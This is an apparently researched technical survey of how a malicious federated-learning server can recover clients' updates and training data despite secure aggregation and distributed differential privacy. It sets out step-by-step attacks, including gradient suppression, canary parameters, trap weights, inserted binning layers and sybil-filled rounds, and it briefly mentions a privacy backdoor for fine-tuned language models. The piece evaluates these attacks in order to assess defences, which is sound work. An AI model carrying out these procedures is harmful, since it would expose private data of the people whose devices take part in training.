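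In tests with artificial updates and 10% of clients in each round, the method recovered P exactly for up to 1,024 clients, given enough rounds. Lam and colleagues also tested it on image classifiers, with 100 clients, 200 rounds and several local training steps per update. They recovered all of P in most settings, but only 6% in the worst one, where clients trained briefly on a changing part of their data.

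They then tried to reconstruct training images and measured the quality in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match. Quality fell from 36.5 decibels for one client's update to 18.8 for the sum of two and 6.1 for the sum of 32. When they separated the sum into individual updates before reconstructing the images, quality returned to the level of the single-client attack.

The attack depends on clients sending nearly the same update each round. Lam and colleagues therefore assume that the server keeps the model fixed across rounds, which means the server does slightly more than observe. The clients' data must also stay much the same. If a client's updates differ slightly, the differences act as noise, and the attack recovers the client's average update.

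Kerkouche and colleagues dropped the fixed model and made the attack fully passive. They point out that the server usually knows P because it selects the clients. Their method, PROLIN, estimates one number per client rather than rebuilding whole updates, since errors in thousands of entries can add up.

To find out which clients trained on a target record, the server needs data similar to the clients'. In each round, it uses this data to compute many example updates, half with the target record and half without. It then trains a detector that scores each update by taking a weighted sum of its entries. This score is linear, so the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their individual scores.

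Suppose the detector scores updates that include the record at about 1 and other updates at about 0. A total score of 2 then suggests that two of the round's clients have the record. Over many rounds with different groups of clients, the server can work out which clients have it. PROLIN gives more weight to rounds in which the detector is accurate. For membership, these are mostly the early rounds.

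Kerkouche and colleagues tested this on three image datasets. Ten of the 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the target record. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the attacker finds most of the five and accuses few others. Accusing every client would score 18%. PROLIN peaked at 79% in one test and 86% in another. Rebuilding whole updates, as Lam and colleagues did, reached 83% after 20 rounds in the first of these tests but then quickly got worse.

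PROLIN needs about twice as many rounds as there are clients, and any such method needs at least as many rounds as clients. Its accuracy falls as the number of clients grows. It also falls as clients hold more data, because a single record then changes the update less. A group of hospitals that train together for months fits these conditions much better than a keyboard app with millions of phones that each take part only occasionally.

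Without a central server, a single round may be enough. Yu, Ji and colleagues (*When Topology Betrays Privacy*, 2026) studied networks in which each participant receives a weighted sum of its neighbours' models. Colluding participants with different neighbours see different sums in the same round, like the three sums in the example above. The colluders do not know the weights, but Yu and colleagues recover them with lattice reduction, a codebreaking technique that finds short vectors in a grid of points.

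In experiments on images, tables and text, colluding participants recovered honest participants' updates and could then use them to reconstruct training data. The full attack needs at least as many colluders as honest participants in the part of the network under attack. It also fails if every participant is connected to every other with equal weights, because all the colluders then see the same sum. The updates themselves can be recovered only in the first round, when all participants start from the same known model.

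### How much does the crowd help?

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for aggregation. It measures leakage by mutual information, which is the average number of bits that the sum reveals about a client's update. For N clients that each compute one gradient on a batch of B records, the leakage in one round is at most

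C·d*/((N − 1)·B) + (d*/2)·log(N/(N − 1)).

Here C is a constant and d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. The second term is the information one contribution would reveal if the other N − 1, each equally strong, acted as Gaussian noise. The first term corrects for gradients that are not exactly Gaussian. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. After T rounds, the bound is T times as large.

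The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the gradients have a convenient statistical form. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that this form excludes many deep networks, so they also estimated the leakage in experiments, including some with clients whose data came from different distributions. Leakage again fell as the number of clients grew. With more than 20 clients, one round leaked less than 2% of the information in a batch of MNIST digits and less than 5% of that in a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs. Image reconstructions also got worse as clients were added.

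These results are more consistent with those of Ngo and colleagues than they seem. In Elkordy and colleagues' bound, leakage grows with the number of directions divided by the number of clients, and Δ² grows with a similar ratio. The two groups differ in what they compare the leakage with. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images contains about 45,000 bits, so a 5% leak is more than 2,200 bits. That exceeds the roughly 1,400 bits in one image, and telling two known updates apart takes only one bit.

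A low average leakage can also hide a total loss of privacy for a few clients. Suppose one client in 10,000 has such unusual data that the sum reveals all 10,000 bits of its update and reveals nothing about the others. The average leakage is then about 1 bit, but differential privacy has to hold for every client, including the one whose update is revealed.

Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which three clients send updates whose last quarter is all zeros, while a fourth client's is not. The server can read that part of the fourth client's update directly from the sum, so the sum does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. The researchers consider this pattern unlikely in training, especially if all clients have similar data. But in a language model with a separate row of weights for each word, it could arise if only one client uses a rare word.

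*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) shows that a sum without added noise can be differentially private only if the gradient of any record a client might hold is a combination of the gradients already in the round. Otherwise, the new record moves the sum in a direction that the other records could not have produced, and an attacker who knows those records will notice.

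For example, 100 clients with 500 records each produce 50,000 gradients. In a model with a million weights, these gradients span at most 50,000 of the million independent directions, so a new record's gradient will usually point at least partly outside them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the condition almost never holds in practice and that added noise is still necessary. They suggest adding it mainly in the directions where the natural variation is too weak.

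Rounding also adds some randomness, which Ngo and colleagues left out of their analysis. Ordinary random rounding leaves whole numbers unchanged and moves other entries by less than one unit, so two updates that are far apart can never round to the same result. *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Youn, Hu and colleagues, 2023) solves this by removing some of the permitted values at random before rounding, so an entry can land further away. This gives a proven guarantee of Rényi differential privacy, a variant that can be converted into ε and δ, without a separate noise step. The protection comes from randomness that the designer controls, which other clients' updates cannot provide.

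## Can a server extract one client's update by sending out altered models?

If secure aggregation is the only protection, a malicious server can extract one client's update in a single round, however many clients take part. The server already sends out the models, so it only has to choose which one each client trains, without breaking the masks or controlling any clients. If every client also adds its share of the differential privacy noise, the server can still isolate the update, but the result includes the combined noise from all clients.

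### Silencing the other clients

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) described the basic attack, in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round (model inconsistency). In the version called gradient suppression, the target client receives the normal model and all other clients receive a model whose gradient is zero for any data. The sum of the updates then equals the target's update.

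The server can produce such a model by "killing" its neurons. Many networks use ReLU, a function that sets a neuron's output and gradient to zero unless z = w·x + b is positive. If the server sets the weights w to 0 and the bias b to −1, z is −1 for every record, so the neuron never has a gradient. In a simple network, the server only has to do this in the first layer and keep the later biases at zero or below.

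In the earlier example of secure aggregation, three clients had the updates 12, 30 and 7. If clients 2 and 3 receive the dead model, their updates become 0. They still add their masks and send 67 and 95, while client 1 sends 50 as before. The total is 212, which wraps to 12, client 1's update.

The attack also works when clients take several training steps and send back their weights. A dead model has zero gradient, so clients return it unchanged after any number of steps, and the server can subtract the known copies from the sum. Pasquini and colleagues give a variant for networks without ReLU. In their examples, they recovered recognisable images by applying gradient inversion to isolated updates.

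A perfect aggregation protocol would not prevent this. Pasquini and colleagues assume an ideal one, in which a trusted party adds up the updates and reveals only the sum, and the attack works just as well. The security proof guarantees that the server learns nothing beyond the sum of the clients' inputs, but it does not cover how those inputs are produced. In federated learning, the server influences them through the model it sends.

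Gradient suppression is easy for the other clients to notice, because a gradient of all zeros almost never occurs in honest training. They could then drop out, and too few clients would remain for the server to remove the target's masks. The target receives a normal model and cannot tell that it is under attack. The server can make the attack less obvious by sending a well-trained model to the others and an untrained one to the target. The others' gradients are then small rather than zero, and the server gets a close approximation of the target's update.

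### Detecting one record with two parameters

The canary-gradient attack is harder to notice because it suppresses the other clients' updates in only a few of the model's parameters. The server uses a canary, a small part of the model that reacts to a particular record, to learn whether the target used that record in the round.

1. The server picks one channel of a normalisation layer, which multiplies its input by a number γ and adds a number β before the result goes through ReLU.
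2. It trains the preceding part of the network so that the channel's output is positive for the record and negative for similar data.
3. It sends this model to the target. If the record is in the target's batch, γ and β get a non-zero gradient. Otherwise their gradient is zero.
4. It sends the other clients a model with γ = β = 0 in that channel, which makes their gradient for both parameters zero.
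5. It checks the two matching entries of the sum. If they are not zero, the target probably used the record.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the canary on an image classifier, where the two parameters made up less than 0.001% of the model. They used three datasets, and in some tests the server trained the canary on a different dataset from the clients'. The canary reacted every time the record was present. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case. Accuracy stayed around 97% when clients took several training steps.

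The test checked each batch with and without the record, so half the cases lacked it. Since the test had 99% accuracy and no misses, it raised a false alarm in about 2% of those cases. If only one batch in 1,000 contained the record, the server would get about 20 false alarms for every correct detection. False alarms can still be informative, because the images that caused them tended to resemble the record.

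Clients would struggle to notice a canary because honest training also produces many zero gradients. The server can place several canaries in one model to check several clients in the same round.

### Making a neuron respond to one record

After isolating a client's update, the server still has to recover training records from it. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers a record exactly if no other record in the batch activates that neuron. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) introduced trap weights, which make neurons respond to only one record more often.

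For each neuron, the server draws random negative numbers for half of the weights. It then flips their signs, shrinks them slightly and shuffles them to get the other half. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the negative weights usually outweigh the positive ones and the neuron stays inactive. With the weights (−1, −0.6, 0.54, 0.9), for instance, a uniform grey record (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives z = −0.08. The record (0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7) is brighter where the weights are positive, so it gives z = 0.57 and activates the neuron. Other neurons have different random weights, so they activate for different records.

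With 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 ImageNet photographs, replacing ordinary random weights with trap weights raised the share of active neurons that isolated a single image from 4.4% to 51.4%. The share of images the server recovered exactly rose from 21.8% to 45.7%. If convolutional layers come before these neurons, the server can set those layers to pass the image through unchanged.

Boenisch and colleagues also tested the attack on film reviews:

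| Reviews in the batch | Recovered exactly with random weights | Recovered exactly with trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 55% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 65% |
| 200 | 13% | 26% |

Recovery falls quickly as the batch grows, and secure aggregation in effect creates a very large batch. If 100 clients each use 100 records, the sum covers 10,000 records, so trap weights alone would recover little from it. Boenisch and colleagues suggest combining trap weights with model inconsistency, so that only the target's records remain in the sum. They later combined trap weights with sybil clients instead.

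### Sorting records with an inserted layer

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that separates the records without suppressing any client's update. The server adds a layer in which every neuron measures the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but has a different threshold. The gradient of a neuron with threshold 0.3 contains all images brighter than 0.3, and the gradient of the next neuron, with threshold 0.5, contains all images brighter than 0.5. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves the images with brightness between 0.3 and 0.5.

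The two three-pixel records from the earlier example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), have average brightnesses of 0.53 and 0.33. Dividing their combined gradients gave only a mixture of the two records, but the inserted layer separates them.

| Neuron's threshold | Records that activate it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Both | (−0.14, −0.37, −0.23) | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | Only the first | (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) | −0.4 |
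| Difference | Only the second | (−0.06, −0.01, −0.03) | −0.1 |

Dividing the last row's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), exactly the second record. The subtraction works because the layer sums its neurons' outputs, so a record has the same effect on every neuron it activates.

The server chooses the thresholds so that a record is equally likely to fall into any of the k intervals, or bins. It needs to know roughly how bright the clients' images are, which it can estimate from a small sample of similar images. A record in a sum of n records is alone in its bin with probability

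(1 − 1/k)^(n−1).

For 64 images and 128 bins, this is 61%. Fowl and colleagues tested this case on ImageNet and recovered most images almost perfectly. The average quality was 76 decibels, while an earlier gradient inversion attack reached 13 decibels with batches of 8 images.

The number of bins has to grow with the number of records. To recover 61% of the 10,000 records in the example above, the server would need about 20,000 bins. Each bin needs one weight for every value in the image, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. The inserted layer would have three billion weights, far too many for a phone.

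A server that wants only one record needs just two bins, one of them very narrow. Fowl and colleagues used this variant to recover a photograph of a minibus from the sum for 16,384 images. They estimate that in about a quarter of all rounds, a well-chosen bin catches exactly one record, regardless of how many records the sum contains. The server does not learn whose record it is unless the content reveals it. The minibus photograph, for example, showed a legible licence plate, which the researchers blanked out before publication.

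*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lets the server tell which client each record came from by giving each client its own convolutional filters in front of the inserted layer. For instance, one client's filters could copy its images to the first block of the layer's inputs and send zeros to all other blocks, while a second client's filters use the second block. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so each client's records affect only the weights of its own block. The gradients remain separate after the server adds them up, and their position shows which client they came from. The layer in the example above would be no smaller with this layout, because although each client's 100 records need only about 200 bins, the layer needs a block of inputs for each of the 100 clients. In a single round, *LOKI* recovered 76–86% of all records, even though the clients trained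 for several steps before sending their updates.

Wang and Li (*Hear No Evil*, 2025) object that inserting a layer is impractical. Common machine learning software reports an error or ignores the weights if the server sends weights for a layer that the client's model lacks. This would stop a server from adding a layer during training, but not from including one in the original design. Some models already have a suitable layer, so the server only has to change its weights. Fowl and colleagues point out that the layer can train normally until the server decides to attack.

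### What if the clients add noise?

Noise does not help if the server is supposed to add it, because a malicious server can leave it out. Pasquini and colleagues noted that the leading implementations at the time relied on the server to add noise.

These attacks defeat secure aggregation alone, but not when it is combined with distributed differential privacy, in which the clients add the noise themselves. A client whose model was altered to produce a zero update still sends its share of the noise. The server can isolate the target's update, but the update still carries the noise from all the clients, so the proven privacy bound holds.

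For the canary, the server must decide whether two entries of the sum contain noise alone or noise plus a gradient, which clipping limits to length c. The curve from Gaussian differential privacy then applies with μ = 1/σ. If the record is present half the time, the server's best possible accuracy is Φ(μ/2).

| Noise multiplier σ | Best possible accuracy of the canary |
|---|---|
| 4 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |
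| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

At σ = 1, the canary's accuracy falls from 99% to at most 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures are for one round, and a server that targets the same client repeatedly can achieve higher accuracy.

Reconstructing an unknown image is harder still. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if its gradient at one neuron had the full length c, a typical entry would be c/√3072, or about c/55. At σ = 1, the noise on each entry would be about 55 times as large as a typical entry. The server could combine all the entries to test for an image it already knows, but the bound also limits how well that test can work.

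Altering the models still gives the server an advantage. In an honest round, the other clients' updates also help hide the target's, and the server cannot tell whose data caused a particular change in the sum. Pasquini and colleagues stress that when the models are altered, any information that gets through the noise clearly belongs to the target. The bound already accounts for this advantage, because it assumes an attacker who knows all the other updates.

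In experiments, far less noise stopped the standard attacks. *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* (Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller, 2026) tested trap weights and the inserted layer on a small image classifier whose clients added noise themselves. At σ = 0.005, fewer than 0.5% of the images reconstructed by either attack were identifiable. This noise level provides no useful formal privacy guarantee, since ε exceeds 100 million and μ is 200 for a single release.

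Wang and colleagues used existing attacks rather than ones designed for noisy updates. An adaptive attacker could, for example, make several neurons isolate the same record and then average the results. Fowl and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and found that images remained recognisable. That figure is not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' noise level, which is measured relative to the clipping norm.

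### Can clients detect or block altered models?

Clients could check that they have all received the same model. Pasquini and colleagues propose that each client sign a short fingerprint of its model and send it to the others through the server. The signatures prevent the server from changing the fingerprints, provided the clients already know each other's public keys. The check can require an extra round of messages, which is a burden for phones with unreliable connections.

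Their second proposal avoids the extra messages by making the masks depend on the model, so two clients compute the same mask only if they have the same model. Suppose client 1 in the earlier example receives a different model and computes the masks 20 and 66 instead of 57 and 81. The masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 97 instead of 49.

Pasquini and colleagues described both checks informally and did not test them. The checks would stop gradient suppression and *LOKI*'s client-specific filters. They would also prevent the server from linking a canary to one client, though it could still learn that some client in the round had the record. But an attacker who knows about the checks can evade them by sending every client the same altered model, as Fowl and colleagues do. The checks also don't suit systems that deliberately give clients different models, such as personalised ones.

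Wang and Li propose that each client check for signs of tampering before it trains. The client takes five training steps on 128 of its records and tracks statistics such as the mean and spread of the weights in the layers that attackers usually alter. If any of them changes abnormally, the client leaves the round. The check takes less than a second on a desktop with a powerful graphics card.

Their results cover one existing attack, in which the server alters the last layer to magnify the gradient of a single class. The highest anomaly score under attack was about 10¹¹, while an honest model stayed below 4,000 throughout training. But the score for the spread of the last layer's weights was about 2,200 under attack, within the honest range. An attacker who avoided the most extreme changes might therefore go unnoticed.

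Wang and Li conclude that altered models are not a serious threat in practice, but they did not test an attacker who knows the detector. An earlier detector's failures give reason to doubt their conclusion. That detector, which looked for a single record that dominates the gradient, missed the inserted layer. Researchers then developed SEER, an attack that trains the model to leak an image while keeping the detector's score low. SEER succeeded more than 90% of the time with batches as large as 512 images.

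Wang and Li argue that SEER fails if clients take several training steps or if the model lacks batch normalisation, a component that many newer networks have replaced. They report no detection results for SEER. The new detector also doesn't monitor the type of normalisation layer in which Pasquini and colleagues placed their canary, although training the canary changes earlier layers too.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) changes the aggregation instead of checking the model. The server sees an entry of the sum only if at least t clients contributed a non-zero value to it, so if every client but the target sends zeros, the target's entries stay hidden.

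Each client adds extra masks to its non-zero entries and reports which entries these are. Helper clients count the contributors to each entry and release its masks only if the count reaches a threshold. If the server lies about who contributed, the helpers' masks do not match those in the sum and the entry remains random. Because colluding clients may report false contributions, the helpers raise the threshold by the number of possible colluders.

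Suimon and colleagues measured the overhead for 256 clients and updates with five million entries. Protecting 10% of the entries, mainly those in layers that attackers tend to use, added 1.6 seconds of computing time for a user and 6 seconds for the server. Users sent and received 21% more data. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 clients, accuracy fell by about one percentage point when the clients had similar data, and by up to five points when each had only two of the ten digits.

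Suimon and colleagues support their security claim with a proof sketch and ran no attacks against the system. The rule depends on how many clients contribute to an entry, not on the size of their contributions. With t = 20, an attacker could try to make 19 clients send values of about 0.01 while the target sends 0.8. The entry would pass the test, and the sum of 0.99 would reveal the target's value fairly precisely. Sending a well-trained model to the other clients and an untrained one to the target would push the values in this direction.

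The lists of non-zero entries create another weakness. A canary's gradient is non-zero only if the record is present, so the server could use the target's list to tell whether the record is present, if the list covers the canary's parameters. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that the lists can reveal properties of a client's data but leave such attacks out of scope. Adding noise to the updates would not remove this weakness, because the lists would still show which entries were non-zero before the noise.

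## How can a server with fake clients recover data despite both defences?

A server that only alters the model still receives the target's update with every client's noise added. Boenisch and colleagues removed most of this noise by grouping the target with fake (sybil) clients that add none. They then recovered images and text from clients protected by both secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy.

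### One round of the attack

In a round with M clients, the attack works as follows.

1. The server registers at least M − 1 sybil clients, possibly long before the attack.
2. It selects the target and M − 1 sybils for the round.
3. It gives the first layer of the model trap weights, which make many neurons respond to only one record, and sends out the model.
4. The target computes its gradient, clips it, adds its noise share and its masks, and sends the result, exactly as the protocol requires.
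5. The sybils send zeros, or other values that the server knows, without any noise.
6. The masks cancel in the sum. The server subtracts the sybils' values, which leaves the target's update plus one noise share.
7. For each neuron, the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get a noisy copy of a record.
8. It groups similar copies and averages each group.

The target's share of the noise has a standard deviation of σc/√(M − 1). With c = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 clients, this is about 0.01. The three-pixel record from the first example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), had a weight gradient of (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20) and a bias gradient of −0.4. Suppose the noise adds 0.01, −0.01 and 0.005 to the weight gradient and 0.01 to the bias gradient. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient then gives (0.18, 0.95, 0.50), close to the original.

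At σ = 1, the noise would be ten times as large. The same division would give (−0.07, 1.53, 0.50), with two of the three values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Noise in the bias gradient is especially damaging because it distorts the divisor for every pixel.

### Averaging repeated copies

Trap weights often give the server several copies of the same record. Boenisch and colleagues tested a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images on a layer with 1,000 neurons. Some images each activated up to 70 neurons that no other image in the batch activated. The noise differs from neuron to neuron, so averaging 25 copies reduces it to a fifth.

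This is why they preferred trap weights to the inserted layer of Fowl and colleagues, which yields only one copy of each record. An inserted layer is also easier for clients to notice than unusual weights.

The server doesn't know in advance which copies show the same record. It first discards copies in which the noise is stronger than the image. It then uses k-means clustering to sort the remaining vectors into k groups of similar ones, and averages each group. This worked best with at least twice as many groups as records in the batch.

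To recover text, the server uses the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a token (a word or word fragment). The server fills the embeddings with random numbers between 0 and 1 so that they differ clearly from one another. It then recovers noisy embeddings from the gradients and looks up the nearest token for each. A slightly distorted embedding is usually still closest to the right token, so the lookup can remove small errors completely. Images can't be corrected this way because they have no such list of permitted values.

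### What did the experiments recover?

The main experiments used c = 1 and σ = 0.1, with 10, 100 or 1,000 clients in a round and 10, 20 or 100 records in the target's batch. With 100 clients and a batch of 20 CIFAR-10 images, some copies were recognisable straight after the division. Others showed several overlapping images or mostly noise. Averaging made the images clearer, especially where the server had many copies.

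The attack also recovered film reviews from the IMDB dataset. It occasionally failed when the model already classified a review correctly, because the gradient was then close to zero and the noise obscured it. On emails and text messages, recovery worsened as the noise increased, and it worsened faster for text messages, probably because they contain fewer tokens.

The clustered images make the results look somewhat better than they are. To display them, Boenisch and colleagues paired each original with the closest group average. A real server has no originals, so for a batch of 20 it would have to look through 40 or more averages and judge which ones show real images.

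In another experiment, the researchers measured how many sybils the server needs. Each round had 50 clients with 20 images each, and they replaced only some of the clients with sybils. The table shows some of their results. The noise column is calculated from the formula for the noise shares.

| Honest clients, including the target | Sybils | Noise left, compared with the planned level | Share of the target's records extracted individually | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
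|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 14% | 0.867 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 48 | 20% | 0.800 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 45 | 32% | 0.633 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 40 | 45% | 0.400 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 30 | 64% | 0.250 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 20 | 78% | 0.133 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0 | 101% | 0 | 0.007 |

For a target surrounded only by sybils, the paper's text gives 95% but the table gives 0.867, though the trend is the same with either figure. The appendix reports roughly 95% for MNIST digits and 59% for the larger photographs of ImageNet, so the 95% in the text may come from the wrong experiment. All the fractions in the table are multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the experiment used three batches of 20 images. If so, 0.867 means that the server extracted 52 of 60 images, while 95% would be 57.

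A more serious problem is that 0.867, the share of images "extracted individually", cannot be read as the share that a person would recognise. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the image with that of the noise, averages only 0.015 even when all other clients are sybils, and the clustering method discards every copy with a ratio below 1. The average includes many very weak copies, so the best ones may be much clearer.

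The fraction falls mainly because the honest clients' records mix with the target's. Forty honest clients contribute 800 images, which compete for the layer's neurons. An adaptive server could prevent this by sending the other honest clients a model with zero gradient, as Pasquini and colleagues did. These clients would still add their noise, so the target's protection would depend only on the noise column. Boenisch and colleagues did not test this combination.

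### Why does clipping protect some records less than others?

Clipping limits the total length of a gradient, but the server extracts records from single neurons. Boenisch and colleagues clipped each layer's gradient to a maximum length of c. If 1,000 neurons in a layer have equally long gradients, each keeps at most c/√1,000, about 0.03c. If one neuron has nearly the whole gradient, it can keep almost c. Each entry receives the same amount of noise in both cases, so the noise obscures the single neuron's gradient less.

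For a CIFAR-10 image, a typical entry of a neuron's weight gradient is again about 1/55 of that gradient's length. The table compares such an entry with the noise the target adds in a round of 100 clients.

| Neurons that share the layer's gradient equally | Gradient length at each neuron, in units of c | Signal-to-noise ratio at σ = 0.1 | Signal-to-noise ratio at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
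| 100 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

Some unevenness arises without interference, because records on which the model makes large errors produce longer gradients. In the experiments, neurons with longer gradients gave clearer copies, so the same noise may protect people with unusual data less.

The server can also make the gradients uneven on purpose. Boenisch and colleagues added an eleventh class, with no images, to a ten-class classifier. They connected this class to 10% of the neurons in the first layer with a weight of one, and to the rest with a weight of zero. The model then wrongly favours the extra class, and this error produces long gradients only at the connected neurons. The total length of the layer's gradient can stay below c, and then clipping doesn't change it.

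With noise of 0.001 on each entry, the copies from these 100 neurons reached a signal-to-noise ratio above 1.5. This is consistent with the calculation behind the table, which gives 1.8 for the same case. But 0.001 is very little noise, and at σ = 0.1 a client would add so little only in a round of about 10,000 clients.

The example images for this method are harder to explain. The settings in their caption are σ = 0.1 and 10 clients, so each entry has noise of 0.033. Even if one neuron had the layer's whole gradient, the noise would be almost twice as large as a typical entry. Boenisch and colleagues still describe a few of the images as having very high fidelity, so they may have used less noise than the amount in the caption.

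Concentrating the gradient lets the server favour a few records at the expense of the rest of the batch, but it doesn't increase the total signal. If 100 neurons hold copies of the same image with a ratio of 0.18 each, averaging them gives a ratio of 1.8, the same as one neuron with the whole gradient. The proven bound already allows for a contribution of the full length c.

### How much protection did the target have?

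A noise multiplier of 0.1 protects clients poorly even when all of them are honest. The table shows μ for a round in which every client is honest and for one in which every client except the target is fake. On Dong and colleagues' scale, the privacy guarantee is borderline at μ = 1 and nearly worthless at μ = 6.

| σ | Clients in the round | Target's noise share, in units of c | μ if all clients are honest | μ if all others are sybils |
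|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.033 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.010 | 9.95 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 10 | 316 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 1 | 100 |

The system in the experiments at σ = 0.1 therefore had almost no formal protection even before the attack. That protection was probably even weaker than the table suggests. If the update to each of the network's six layers can have length c, the whole update can be √6 (about 2.4) times as long, and μ grows by the same factor.

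At σ = 1 with 100 clients, the target's noise would be ten times as large as in the published images. The server would need 100 times as many copies to average the noise down to the same level, but trap weights gave at most about 70 copies of any image. Even if the whole gradient came from a single photograph, the noise on each entry would be more than five times the signal. The published images therefore don't show that a server could recover detailed photographs in this setting.

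Reconstruction is hard, however, and the target would have very little privacy even if it failed. With μ = 9.95, a server that knows a candidate update could tell almost without error whether the target sent it.

The weak noise in the experiments also represents a more realistic case, because each client adds the same amount of noise at σ = 0.1 with 100 clients as at σ = 1 with 10,000. In the larger round, the guarantee for honest clients is a respectable μ = 1, but a target surrounded by sybils would be as exposed as the clients in the published images. The server would need 9,999 sybils instead of 99 to exploit this.

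Better reconstruction methods can extract more from the same noisy gradient. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the attack computes the gradient that the current image would produce and adjusts the image to bring that gradient closer to the leaked one. The patterns the model learned from its training images help fill in details hidden by the noise in the gradient.

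They tested it on 256×256-pixel photographs of faces and compared it with seven earlier attacks. The table gives the image quality in decibels.

| Standard deviation of the noise on each entry | Quality of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28.0 dB |
| 0.03 | 24.1 dB |
| 0.1 | 15.0 dB |
| 0.3 | 9.0 dB |

At a noise level of 0.1, the best earlier attack reached 13.9 decibels, so the improvement was only about one decibel. The levels 0.01 and 0.1 match the noise shares for 100 clients at σ = 0.1 and σ = 1, but Meng and colleagues added noise to the full gradient without clipping it. Clipping could make the gradient much shorter, and the same noise would then hide more of it.

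The test also favoured the attacker in other ways. The gradient came from a single image, and the generator had trained on faces. The pictures improved, then worsened as the attack began to reproduce the effects of the noise. The reported figures come from the point when the pictures were best, which an attacker without the original image would have to guess.

Without noise, quality fell from 41.1 decibels for one image to 12.1 for a batch of eight. A server could try to avoid this loss by first using trap weights to separate the records and then applying the generator to each noisy copy.

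Research on altered models now also covers language models. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes a privacy backdoor, which is a hidden change to a model's weights that makes it leak training data. The attack targets federated fine-tuning, in which clients further train an existing language model, and one of its aims is to get around secure aggregation. To attack both defences, a server could combine the backdoor with sybils, which would keep the other clients' noise out of the sum.

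### Could a server really fill a round with fake clients?

The best-known precedent is Google's experiment with 189 fake devices in Gboard training. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) tested whether the finished model would memorise rare phrases. They made up 27 phrases of five random Spanish words and gave each phrase to 1, 4 or 16 fake devices, which trained alongside real phones.

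The model did not memorise any phrase that only one device had, even when all 200 of that device's sentences were copies of it. It memorised all six phrases that appeared on 16 devices with at least 14 copies on each. The researchers assumed the server was trustworthy in this privacy test, and the fake devices did not try to expose anyone's update.

The experiment shows that an operator can add fake clients to a working system and have them selected unusually often. Each fake device took part in about 1,150 of 2,000 rounds, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone. Real phones train only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and the system makes them wait before they take part again. The fake devices were always available and ignored the waiting times.

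On average, about 109 of the 20,000 clients in each round, or 0.5%, were fake, so the experiment does not show that anyone has filled a round with sybils. If the clients had been adding the noise and the fake ones had added none, the standard deviation of the total noise would have fallen by only 0.3%. An attacker would need 19,999 sybils to make one phone the only real client in a round of this size.

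A server could instead run a smaller round, unless the clients enforce a minimum size. With 189 sybils, it could run a round of 190 clients in which the target's phone is the only real one. At σ = 1, the target would then have a μ of about 14. Boenisch and colleagues expect fake devices to cost a lot of money, which limits the attack to organisations that can afford them. The company that runs the training is best placed to carry it out.

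The attack is less plausible when a few organisations that know each other train together. In a group of ten hospitals, for example, a real hospital would notice if the other nine were fake. Real participants could still collude with the server, which would have the same effect on the noise.

### Reusing noise across rounds

DP-FTRL, the training method that needs no secret random sampling, adds noise in each round that partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced the method, and Google soon adopted it. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Spanish next-word model from February 2022 was Google's first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers everything a user contributes and corresponds to a μ of about 1.3.

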